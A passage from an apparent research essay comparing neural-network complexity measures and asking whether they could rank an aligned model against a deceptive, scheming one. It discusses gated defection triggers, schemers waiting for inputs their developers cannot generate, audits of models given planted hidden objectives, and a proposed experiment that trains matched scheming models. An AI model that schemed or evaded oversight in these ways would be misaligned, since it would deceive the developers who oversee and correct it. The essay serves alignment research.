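In the second row, local volume gives the opposite result from the other three measures. Fan et al. studied different networks from Bereska et al. and DeMoss et al., so the disagreement could come from the networks or the measures.

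The third row has both answers for local volume. Scherlis and Belrose deliberately spoiled one of two classifiers, while Fan and colleagues gave their better networks more data. A network trained on more data has probably learned more as well as generalising better, and both can affect its volume. But extra data can't explain Fan and colleagues' result in the second row, because a network that groks trains on the same examples throughout.

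### Why two measures can disagree

The measures describe different objects. Retraining a sparse autoencoder can change a concept's feature count, and adding labels can change the ratio between two concepts' description lengths. Neither changes the network's weights, so its LLC and local volume stay the same.

Measures of the same object can also disagree because they use different tolerances. Suppose solution A has an LLC of 10 and solution B an LLC of 12, but the constant in B's volume law is a million times larger. At a tolerance of 0.01, B's region is 100 times the size of A's, so B is simpler by volume. At 0.0001, A's region is 100 times the size of B's, so A is simpler. Both rankings are correct at their tolerances. The LLC always ranks A as simpler, which is also correct, because it describes the limit of small tolerances.

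The Pythia experiments used very different tolerances, usually a KL divergence of 0.01 nats for local volume and a rise of 0.5 in the loss for compressibility. The LLC has no explicit tolerance, but its estimate equals nβ times the average rise in loss during sampling. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss was on average about 3.3 nats above the trained network's. They chose 30 because the value recommended by theory gave unstable estimates.

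The measures also use different reference distributions. Scherlis and Belrose's measure uses a Gaussian, so weights far from zero add more complexity than weights near it, whereas a quantisation grid uses the same number of bits for every value in its range.

Finally, the estimators err in different ways. Probes and compressors can only overestimate the length of the shortest description, and the local volume estimator almost always does too. LLC estimates can be too high or too low.

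### Fifteen million or a few hundred

The largest numerical disagreement is over the exponent in the volume law. For Pythia 31M, local volume gives an exponent of half the number of parameters, or about 15 million, while LLC estimates for the Pythia models are in the hundreds.

One of two explanations Scherlis and Belrose offer is that they measured the change in the model's outputs instead of its loss. If a model gets better at French and worse at German, its average loss may stay the same even though its outputs have changed. The region of similar outputs can therefore be narrower than the region of similar loss. This can't be the full explanation, though, because some changes to the weights leave every output the same, and those directions are flat by either criterion.

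Their other explanation is that the Gaussian distribution limits how much flat directions can contribute. It keeps the volume finite, but a small example suggests that this alone doesn't raise the exponent. Suppose the cost is w₁², the weight w₂ has no effect, and both weights have a standard Gaussian distribution. The volume, measured as the share of weight settings with a cost within the tolerance, is 8.0% at a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.80% at 0.0001. Cutting the tolerance a hundredfold shrinks the volume tenfold, so the exponent is 1/2, the same as without the Gaussian. A regular model with two weights would have an exponent of 1.

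The choice of estimator may matter more. Suppose half of a network's N weights each add w² to the cost and the other half have no effect. The volume of weights with cost below a tolerance ε then scales as ε^(N/4). But a random direction divides its length about equally between the two halves, so the cost at distance r is about r²/2 and reaches ε at r = √(2ε). The estimated volume is proportional to r^N, so it scales as ε^(N/2), which is the exponent for a regular model where every weight affects the cost.

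The LLC estimates, by contrast, can be far too low. If Pythia 31M were regular, with the loss rising by only 0.00003w² in each of its 31 million directions, its true coefficient would be 15.5 million. With the values that Urdshals and colleagues used, an nβ of 30 and a localisation strength of 300, each direction would add about 0.000003 to the estimate, which would come to about 93.

So a network with an exponent of 15.5 million could produce an estimate of about 100, and a network with a much lower exponent could appear to have an exponent of N/2. We can't determine the true value from either result. Scherlis and Belrose suggest calculating volumes from a series of Langevin sampling runs, the method behind LLC estimates. This would be much slower, but it could provide a reference for checking their estimator.

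### Rescaling the weights

Some measures can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a hidden layer and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to criticise the idea that networks generalise well when they sit in flat regions of the loss. They proved that any solution where the loss has some curvature can be rescaled into an equivalent one with arbitrarily high curvature.

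Volume can also fail because the region around a solution can be infinite. In the two-weight network that should compute 6x, the region where the product of the weights is between 5.9 and 6.1 has an area of 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10. It has another 0.46 between 10 and 100, and the same for each further factor of ten, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens around every nonzero solution of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so ordinary volume ranks all these solutions as equally simple.

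In theory, rescaling the weights does not change the LLC. It stretches the region in some directions and squeezes it in others by fixed factors, which changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. The same is true of any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. However, rescaling can change estimates of the LLC. For the two-weight network, the settings used for Pythia would give about 0.36 at the weights 2 and 3, and 0.48 at 12 and 0.5, although the true value is 1/2 at both. Furman and Lau's adjustments to the sampler are meant to remove this kind of error.

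| Measure | Effect of rescaling a hidden layer |
|---|---|
| LLC | The true value stays the same, but estimates can shift |
| Local volume under a Gaussian | Changes |
| Quantisation with one grid for the whole network | Changes |
| Quantisation with a grid scaled to each weight matrix | Stays the same |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | Changes |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Stays the same |
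| Linear probe on the layer | The best probe just rescales its own weights |
| SAE with a fixed sparsity penalty | Can change, because the penalty matters more when activations are small |
| TopK SAE | Stays the same |

Rescaling the weights can greatly change the local volume even when the function stays the same. For example, the weight pairs (12, 0.5) and (2, 3) both compute 6x, but the Gaussian density is about 10²⁸ times lower at the first pair. The results for noise also fit the Pythia experiments, where proportional noise mostly tracked the LLC and fixed-size noise showed no simple pattern.

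### Predicting which networks generalise

Researchers have compared complexity measures on a much larger scale to see which predict generalisation. These studies show how easily a plausible measure can fail, but they don't test whether a measure identifies simple goals.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and calculated over 40 measures. For their main analysis they varied seven training settings, such as depth and learning rate, with three values each. They used rank correlation to check whether each measure ranked the networks by their *generalisation gap*, the difference between test and training error. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They stopped every run at about the same training loss so that differences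 in loss would not predict the gap.

A high correlation can be misleading, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362 overall. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in one setting at a time, then averaged over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this controlled test. A well-known theoretical bound, based on how much each layer can stretch its input, scored −0.434, so networks that it rated as more complex tended to generalise better. Measures of sharpness did best, and one that scaled its perturbations to the size of each weight scored 0.516.

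Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that even controlled averages hide failures. They compared networks that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each, and tested how well 24 measures predicted which network would generalise better. Every measure was wrong for every pair of seeds in at least one comparison. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data well. Changes in width were harder to judge, because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

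This worst-case test is the relevant one for an argument about two particular goals, because a measure that is right on average could still always be wrong about those two.

A complexity measure can be unaffected by rescaling a layer and still be unreliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, studied one such measure, the path norm, which adds up the products of squared weights along every route through a network. When they cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm on small training sets rose from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, while test error barely changed.

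Zhang and Louis also examined generalisation bounds based on compressing the network. The complexity term in these bounds hardly changed as the training set grew, for either an easy or a hard set of images. A different measure, the probability that random weights fit the training data, tracked how hard the data were. But it has one value for each architecture and dataset, so it can't distinguish two trained networks that fit the same data.

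Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, got better results by using sharpness and complexity together. They tested the prediction that a network both less sharp and less complex than another should have a smaller generalisation gap. For an 18-layer network without normalisation layers, with the size of the weights as the complexity measure, the prediction failed 49.5% of the time when they measured sharpness as curvature at the solution. It failed 3.4% of the time when they measured how much the loss rose after random changes of roughly half the size of each weight. The distance at which they measured sharpness usually mattered much more than which summary of curvature they used, so the choice of distance can cause more disagreement between measures than the choice of formula.

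When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, the size of the weights, used alongside ordinary curvature, had a failure rate of 65.6%. Replacing it with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs cut the rate to 4.1%, though this measure still failed in 31.3% of comparisons for one wide network without normalisation. It can also miss deception, because two networks that give the same outputs on the chosen inputs get the same complexity, even if they would behave differently on others.

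## What ranking an aligned goal against a deceptive one would take

An aligned model and a deceptive one behave the same way on their training tasks. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues from this that only the biases of training can determine which of the two developers get. The matching behavior also means that any measure based purely on training outputs must give both models the same score. Measures that use the weights or activations could still tell them apart, but the difference they find may not be in the goal.

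### What a measure can see when the outputs match

Suppose a schemer's output is its usual answer plus g × m. Here m is a list of 1,000 numbers that determine what it does when it defects, and g is a gate that equals zero on every training input. If g moves slightly away from zero, some of the bad behaviour appears in the output and the training loss rises in proportion to g². This adds 1/2 to the LLC, whether m has 1,000 numbers or one. On inputs where the gate is open, every number in m affects the output, so m could add up to 500 to the volume exponent for KL divergence measured on those inputs.

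A real schemer's goal would be active in training, because it is the reason the schemer behaves well. But almost any long-term goal would give it the same reason, so the weights that determine which goal it has can vary without affecting the loss. In Hubinger's account, SGD then stops changing the goal, except through regularisation. An aligned model's outputs depend on which goal it has. If k extra parameters specify that goal and the loss constrains each of them, they add about k/2 to the LLC. If the schemer's extra reasoning and its gate need r such parameters, they add about r/2. The schemer has the lower LLC if r is smaller than k, which is roughly what the simplicity argument claims, but nobody knows either number.

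| Measure | What it can detect on training inputs | What it misses there |
|---|---|---|
| LLC, based on loss | How precisely the loss constrains the weights, including any gate | What the model would do after training |
| Local volume, based on KL divergence | The same, plus changes in the outputs that leave the average loss unchanged | What the model would do after training |
| Probes and feature counts | Information in the activations, such as signs that the input is a test | Whether that information is part of a goal |

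Researchers could also measure KL divergence on inputs unlike the training data, but they have to produce the right inputs. In a reply below the talk, Hubinger points out that a model might defect only on inputs its developers can't generate, since recognising an input can be easier than producing it. For example, a schemer could wait to defect until it sees the prime factors of a particular very large number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but its developers may have no way to find them.

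*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes detect internal conflict rather than values, so a model that sincerely holds a harmful goal can look aligned. A schemer should be easier to catch because it has such a conflict, but detecting the conflict doesn't measure the complexity of the schemer's goal.

### The goal's length given what both models know

An aligned model and a deceptive one both need to understand what their designers want, whether to pursue it or to fake pursuing it. That knowledge may take up far more of the network than the goal does. The ranking should therefore compare how many extra bits it takes to specify each goal in a model that already has the knowledge.

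In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith doubts that this number varies much between goals. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complex concept, but once a model has learned both, pursuing it may take hardly any more parameters than pursuing pleasure. The goal could just be a *pointer* to the concept, an instruction to "go for that".

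Pointers can still differ in length. In Carlsmith's illustration, a model stores its concepts in a numbered database, with pleasure at entry 15 and wabi-sabi at entry 125,355. The first number takes about 4 bits to write and the second about 17. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. Assuming one parameter per bit, Carlsmith concludes that an aligned goal needs at most about 50 extra parameters, one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

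A schemer has an advantage because many different concepts could serve as its goal. If one concept in 1,000 could motivate scheming, the first suitable one in a list of concepts would be around number 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to specify. If the intended goal takes 50 bits, the schemer's goal takes 40 fewer.

Whether 40 bits is a lot depends on why training favours simplicity. It is a negligible share of the model's parameters, but as a ratio of volumes it is a factor of about a trillion. Hubinger, who reasons in terms of volume, describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning they need that much extra pressure to make training favour an aligned model. He thinks 10 bits would be manageable and 10,000 much worse, and says it is unclear which is closer to the truth. In a comment, he said he would be surprised if the gap were as small as one or two bits in either direction.

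### Can an aligned model use the same pointer?

In *Sticky goals*, Hubinger argues that turning an existing goal into a long-term one is about equally hard however complex the training objective is, but building a pointer to the training objective gets harder as the objective gets more complex. A commenter objected that a schemer also needs such a pointer, because it has to know what the training process rewards to pretend to pursue it. Hubinger answered that the schemer can work out what its trainers want each time it runs and hold the result only in its activations, so it doesn't need to store the pointer in its weights.

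The commenter replied that an aligned model could do the same. Its goal could be "do whatever that procedure says the trainers want", which seems about as short as an arbitrary goal such as "maximise hydrogen". Robert Kirk made a similar point in response to the talk. If the schemer's world model contains a full specification of the training objective, an aligned model's goal can refer to the same specification. If only the schemer's world model contains it, that world model is more complex than the aligned model's.

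After a conversation with Hubinger, the commenter accepted his position, but only for the case where training selects purely for simplicity. In that case, the world model may be little more than a model of physics, and the network works everything else out as it runs. The weights then contain no concept of what the trainers want, so an aligned goal has nothing in the weights to point to.

That seems a poor description of current language models, whose weights appear to contain many human concepts. Nadaf, for example, found directions for reckless and careful speakers in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. If a model also already represents "what the developers intended", the schemer's goal could be only slightly simpler to specify than the aligned one.

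However, a pointer can be slightly wrong. Hubinger compares an aligned model that uses a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If that thing isn't its mother, the duckling keeps following it even after learning which duck is. Training must therefore make the pointer precise, with examples that distinguish the right target from similar ones. A schemer needs no such correction, since it always acts on its best current understanding of what training rewards. This is the strongest part of the case that a schemer saves some complexity, and it makes the dispute about precision, which the LLC and local volume are designed to measure.

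But a measure of the whole network can't isolate the precision of a pointer. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) acknowledges that LLC measurements can't by themselves show which computation a change reflects, and that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to check them against. To restrict the LLC to a "goal component", researchers would first have to find that component.

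### A hundred bits in a billion

Even if the measures work in principle, the difference may be too small to detect. Scherlis and Belrose estimated about 1.2 billion bits for the 31-million-parameter Pythia model. If an aligned goal and a deceptive one differ by 100 bits, the difference is one part in 12 million of that estimate. They rounded the exponent of the estimated volume to two digits, and that rounding alone covers a range of about 33 million bits.

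The estimator's tendency to underestimate volumes also causes errors much larger than 100 bits. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid whose curvatures follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the mean. If we ignore the Gaussian prior and use no preconditioning, the typical estimate is too low by a quarter of a bit per parameter, or nearly 8 million bits. This error would cancel in a comparison only if it matched in both networks to within about one part in 78,000.

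Random noise adds to this error. In the same example, estimates from single directions have a standard deviation of about 5,700 bits. (The paper's variance formula has an extra factor of the number of parameters, apparently by mistake, and would give about 32 million bits.) Preconditioning should reduce both errors, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

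The LLC has a similar problem. At a tolerance of one in a million, each unit of the LLC is worth about 20 bits, so a 100-bit gap corresponds to an LLC difference of 5. In Elliott and colleagues' mouse experiments, the standard deviation of the LLC across training runs was 47 for corner-seeking policies and 85 for cheese-seeking ones. At that spread, researchers would need about 1,500 networks of each kind for a difference of 5 to reach two standard errors.

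A better approach is to start both models from the same parent and measure only what changed. The changes made by the attack on Llama 3 8B that Khilar cites fit in 100,000 bits, and 100 bits is one part in 1,000 of that. For the rank-1 adapter with 676,416 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, 100 bits is about one part in 108,000. Measuring either fraction is still difficult, but much easier than measuring one part in 12 million.

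### Models with a planted objective

Researchers can measure such a change only if the goal is at least partly localised. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the idea of a separate "goal slot", and Hubinger calls his own clean division of models into types "almost certainly false". He expects real systems to be a messy mix of several types.

The nearest evidence comes from models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden objective and then audited. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams uncovered an objective planted in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) builds on that exercise with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example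 conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using one of two methods. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

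Features have done better in other audits. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used small adapters to plant three objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The study trained an SAE on the part of the activations that a dictionary built from reference models failed to explain. The SAE's top features directly matched the planted objective. For the dessert, they responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". Their average activation was 5.2 to 21.8 times as high on prompts related to the objective as on control prompts. With more standard methods, the highest-ranked feature related to the objective was ninth or twelfth.

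*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied models that conceal something they know. While one model refused to reveal a user's gender, its activations contained strong signals for "female". *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that SAE methods were the best earlier technique for reading the activations in this task. For two other secrets, the best technique was the *logit lens*, which turns a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word.

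These results show that a planted objective can leave a compact, readable trace, but an objective that arises naturally might not. A small adapter limits how complex the planted change can be, and the dessert study compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't. Researchers studying a suspected schemer wouldn't know which prompts to use.

How easily an auditor can find an objective also depends on how researchers planted it. The text-completion tool succeeded on 86.6% of the document-trained models that had the weaker training against confessing, but its gains were modest on models trained with conversations, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An objective's measured complexity might also depend on how it was planted.

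*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) instead looks for a compact description of the reward. It compares successive versions of a model during alignment training and tries to reproduce the reward by combining a few readable objectives in a simple function, such as a linear regression. Success would suggest that training rewards something compact, but the model could still have learned a different or more complex goal.

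### An experiment with matched pairs

No published study appears to have applied a complexity measure to matched aligned and deceptive models. The closest may be *Rift* (2026), which studied single answers from GPT-2. In the small model, *residual rank*, a quantity calculated from the activations, averaged 0.165 for deceptive answers, 0.076 for honest ones and 0.077 for a "naive liar". The naive liar gives the same wrong answers without the conflict with its knowledge, so wrongness alone doesn't explain the gap. But *Rift* compared ways of answering a question, not trained models with different goals.

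Researchers could run a more direct test as follows:

1. **Give the models the same knowledge.** Copy one open model and train every copy on the same documents about its developers, its training and its eventual release.
2. **Plant the goals and swap them.** Choose two goals, such as collecting gold and collecting hydrogen. For each training task, make one model that values the task for its own sake and one that does it only to pursue the other goal later.
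3. **Match the behaviour.** Continue training both models in a pair on the same task data until their losses are equal and the KL divergence between them is below a fixed limit on new task prompts. Then check that only the schemer defects when it appears to have been released.
4. **Add controls.** Train some copies to misbehave after a simple trigger, as the sleeper agents did, with no long-term goal. Train others to memorise arbitrary preferences of 10, 100 and 1,000 random bits. A measure that can't rank those preferences by length has little chance with goals.
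5. **Measure the change from the parent.** Record the LLC and local volume with only the new weights free to vary, and the smallest adapter that preserves the behaviour. Repeat this on task prompts and on prompts where the models diverge.
6. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Publish the settings, the main measure and the predicted ranking before training, and use at least 12 pairs with different random seeds. If the measure were guessing, it would put the predicted model first in ten or more of 12 pairs only 1.9% of the time.

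Swapping the goals separates the cost of scheming from the cost of a particular goal. Suppose the measurements, in made-up units, are as follows:

| Training task | Aligned model | Schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | 100 (wants gold) | 120 (wants hydrogen) |
| Collect hydrogen | 90 (wants hydrogen) | 130 (wants gold) |

On average, wanting hydrogen instead of gold reduces complexity by 10 units, and scheming adds 30. The simplicity argument would fail here, because the simpler goal doesn't offset the complexity that scheming adds. If scheming added only 5 units, the schemer that wants hydrogen would be simpler than the model that honestly collects gold.

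The main weakness is that researchers would be deliberately training models to have the deceptive goal. That training may leave traces that natural scheming wouldn't, as Anthropic warned about its sleeper agents. Using both of Sheshadri and colleagues' training methods would show whether the ranking depends on the method, but not whether it holds for models that start scheming without such training.

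### Would the ranking predict what training produces?

Even a correct ranking might not predict anything about SGD, because the free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. One reason is that SGD's noise is stronger in steeply curved directions.

The order of events in training may also matter. Hubinger calls this *path dependence*. If a model learns a substitute goal early and only later understands its training process, SGD may take whichever next step improves performance fastest, even if that leads to a more complex model overall. As evidence that the path can matter, he cites copies of BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. As evidence against this, he cites work by Mingard and colleagues, in which gradient descent found particular networks with about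 the same probability as random sampling would. He leans slightly towards thinking the path matters little.

*Sticky goals* proposes an experiment to test whether a goal survives further training. Researchers would train an agent to build diamond houses in one area of the video game Minecraft, then lock it out of that area and reward it for collecting diamonds, with periods in between when it could do anything. If it went back to building houses in those periods, its original goal would have survived. One commenter offered to bet 10 to 1 that it mostly wouldn't. In another comment, someone predicted that the agent would be too poor at planning for the result to say much about deception.

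The ranking could matter even though SGD isn't Bayesian. Scherlis and Belrose consider it plausible that SGD samples unevenly within a region of low loss, but that its chance of landing in each region is roughly proportional to the region's volume. If the Bayesian result does apply, a difference of only 0.5 in the LLC multiplies the odds by about 1,000 after a million observations. Wang and Murfet also provide some experimental support, having used predicted changes in the LLC to shift which of two rules their bracket networks learned.

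Researchers could also avoid the question of whether SGD is Bayesian by measuring the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, as Scherlis and Belrose suggest. This share is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. In small networks, researchers could estimate it by training many copies and counting how many learn the behaviour. Comparing those frequencies with the complexity rankings would show how well the rankings predict the outcome of training, although a network small enough to train thousands of times is probably too small to scheme.
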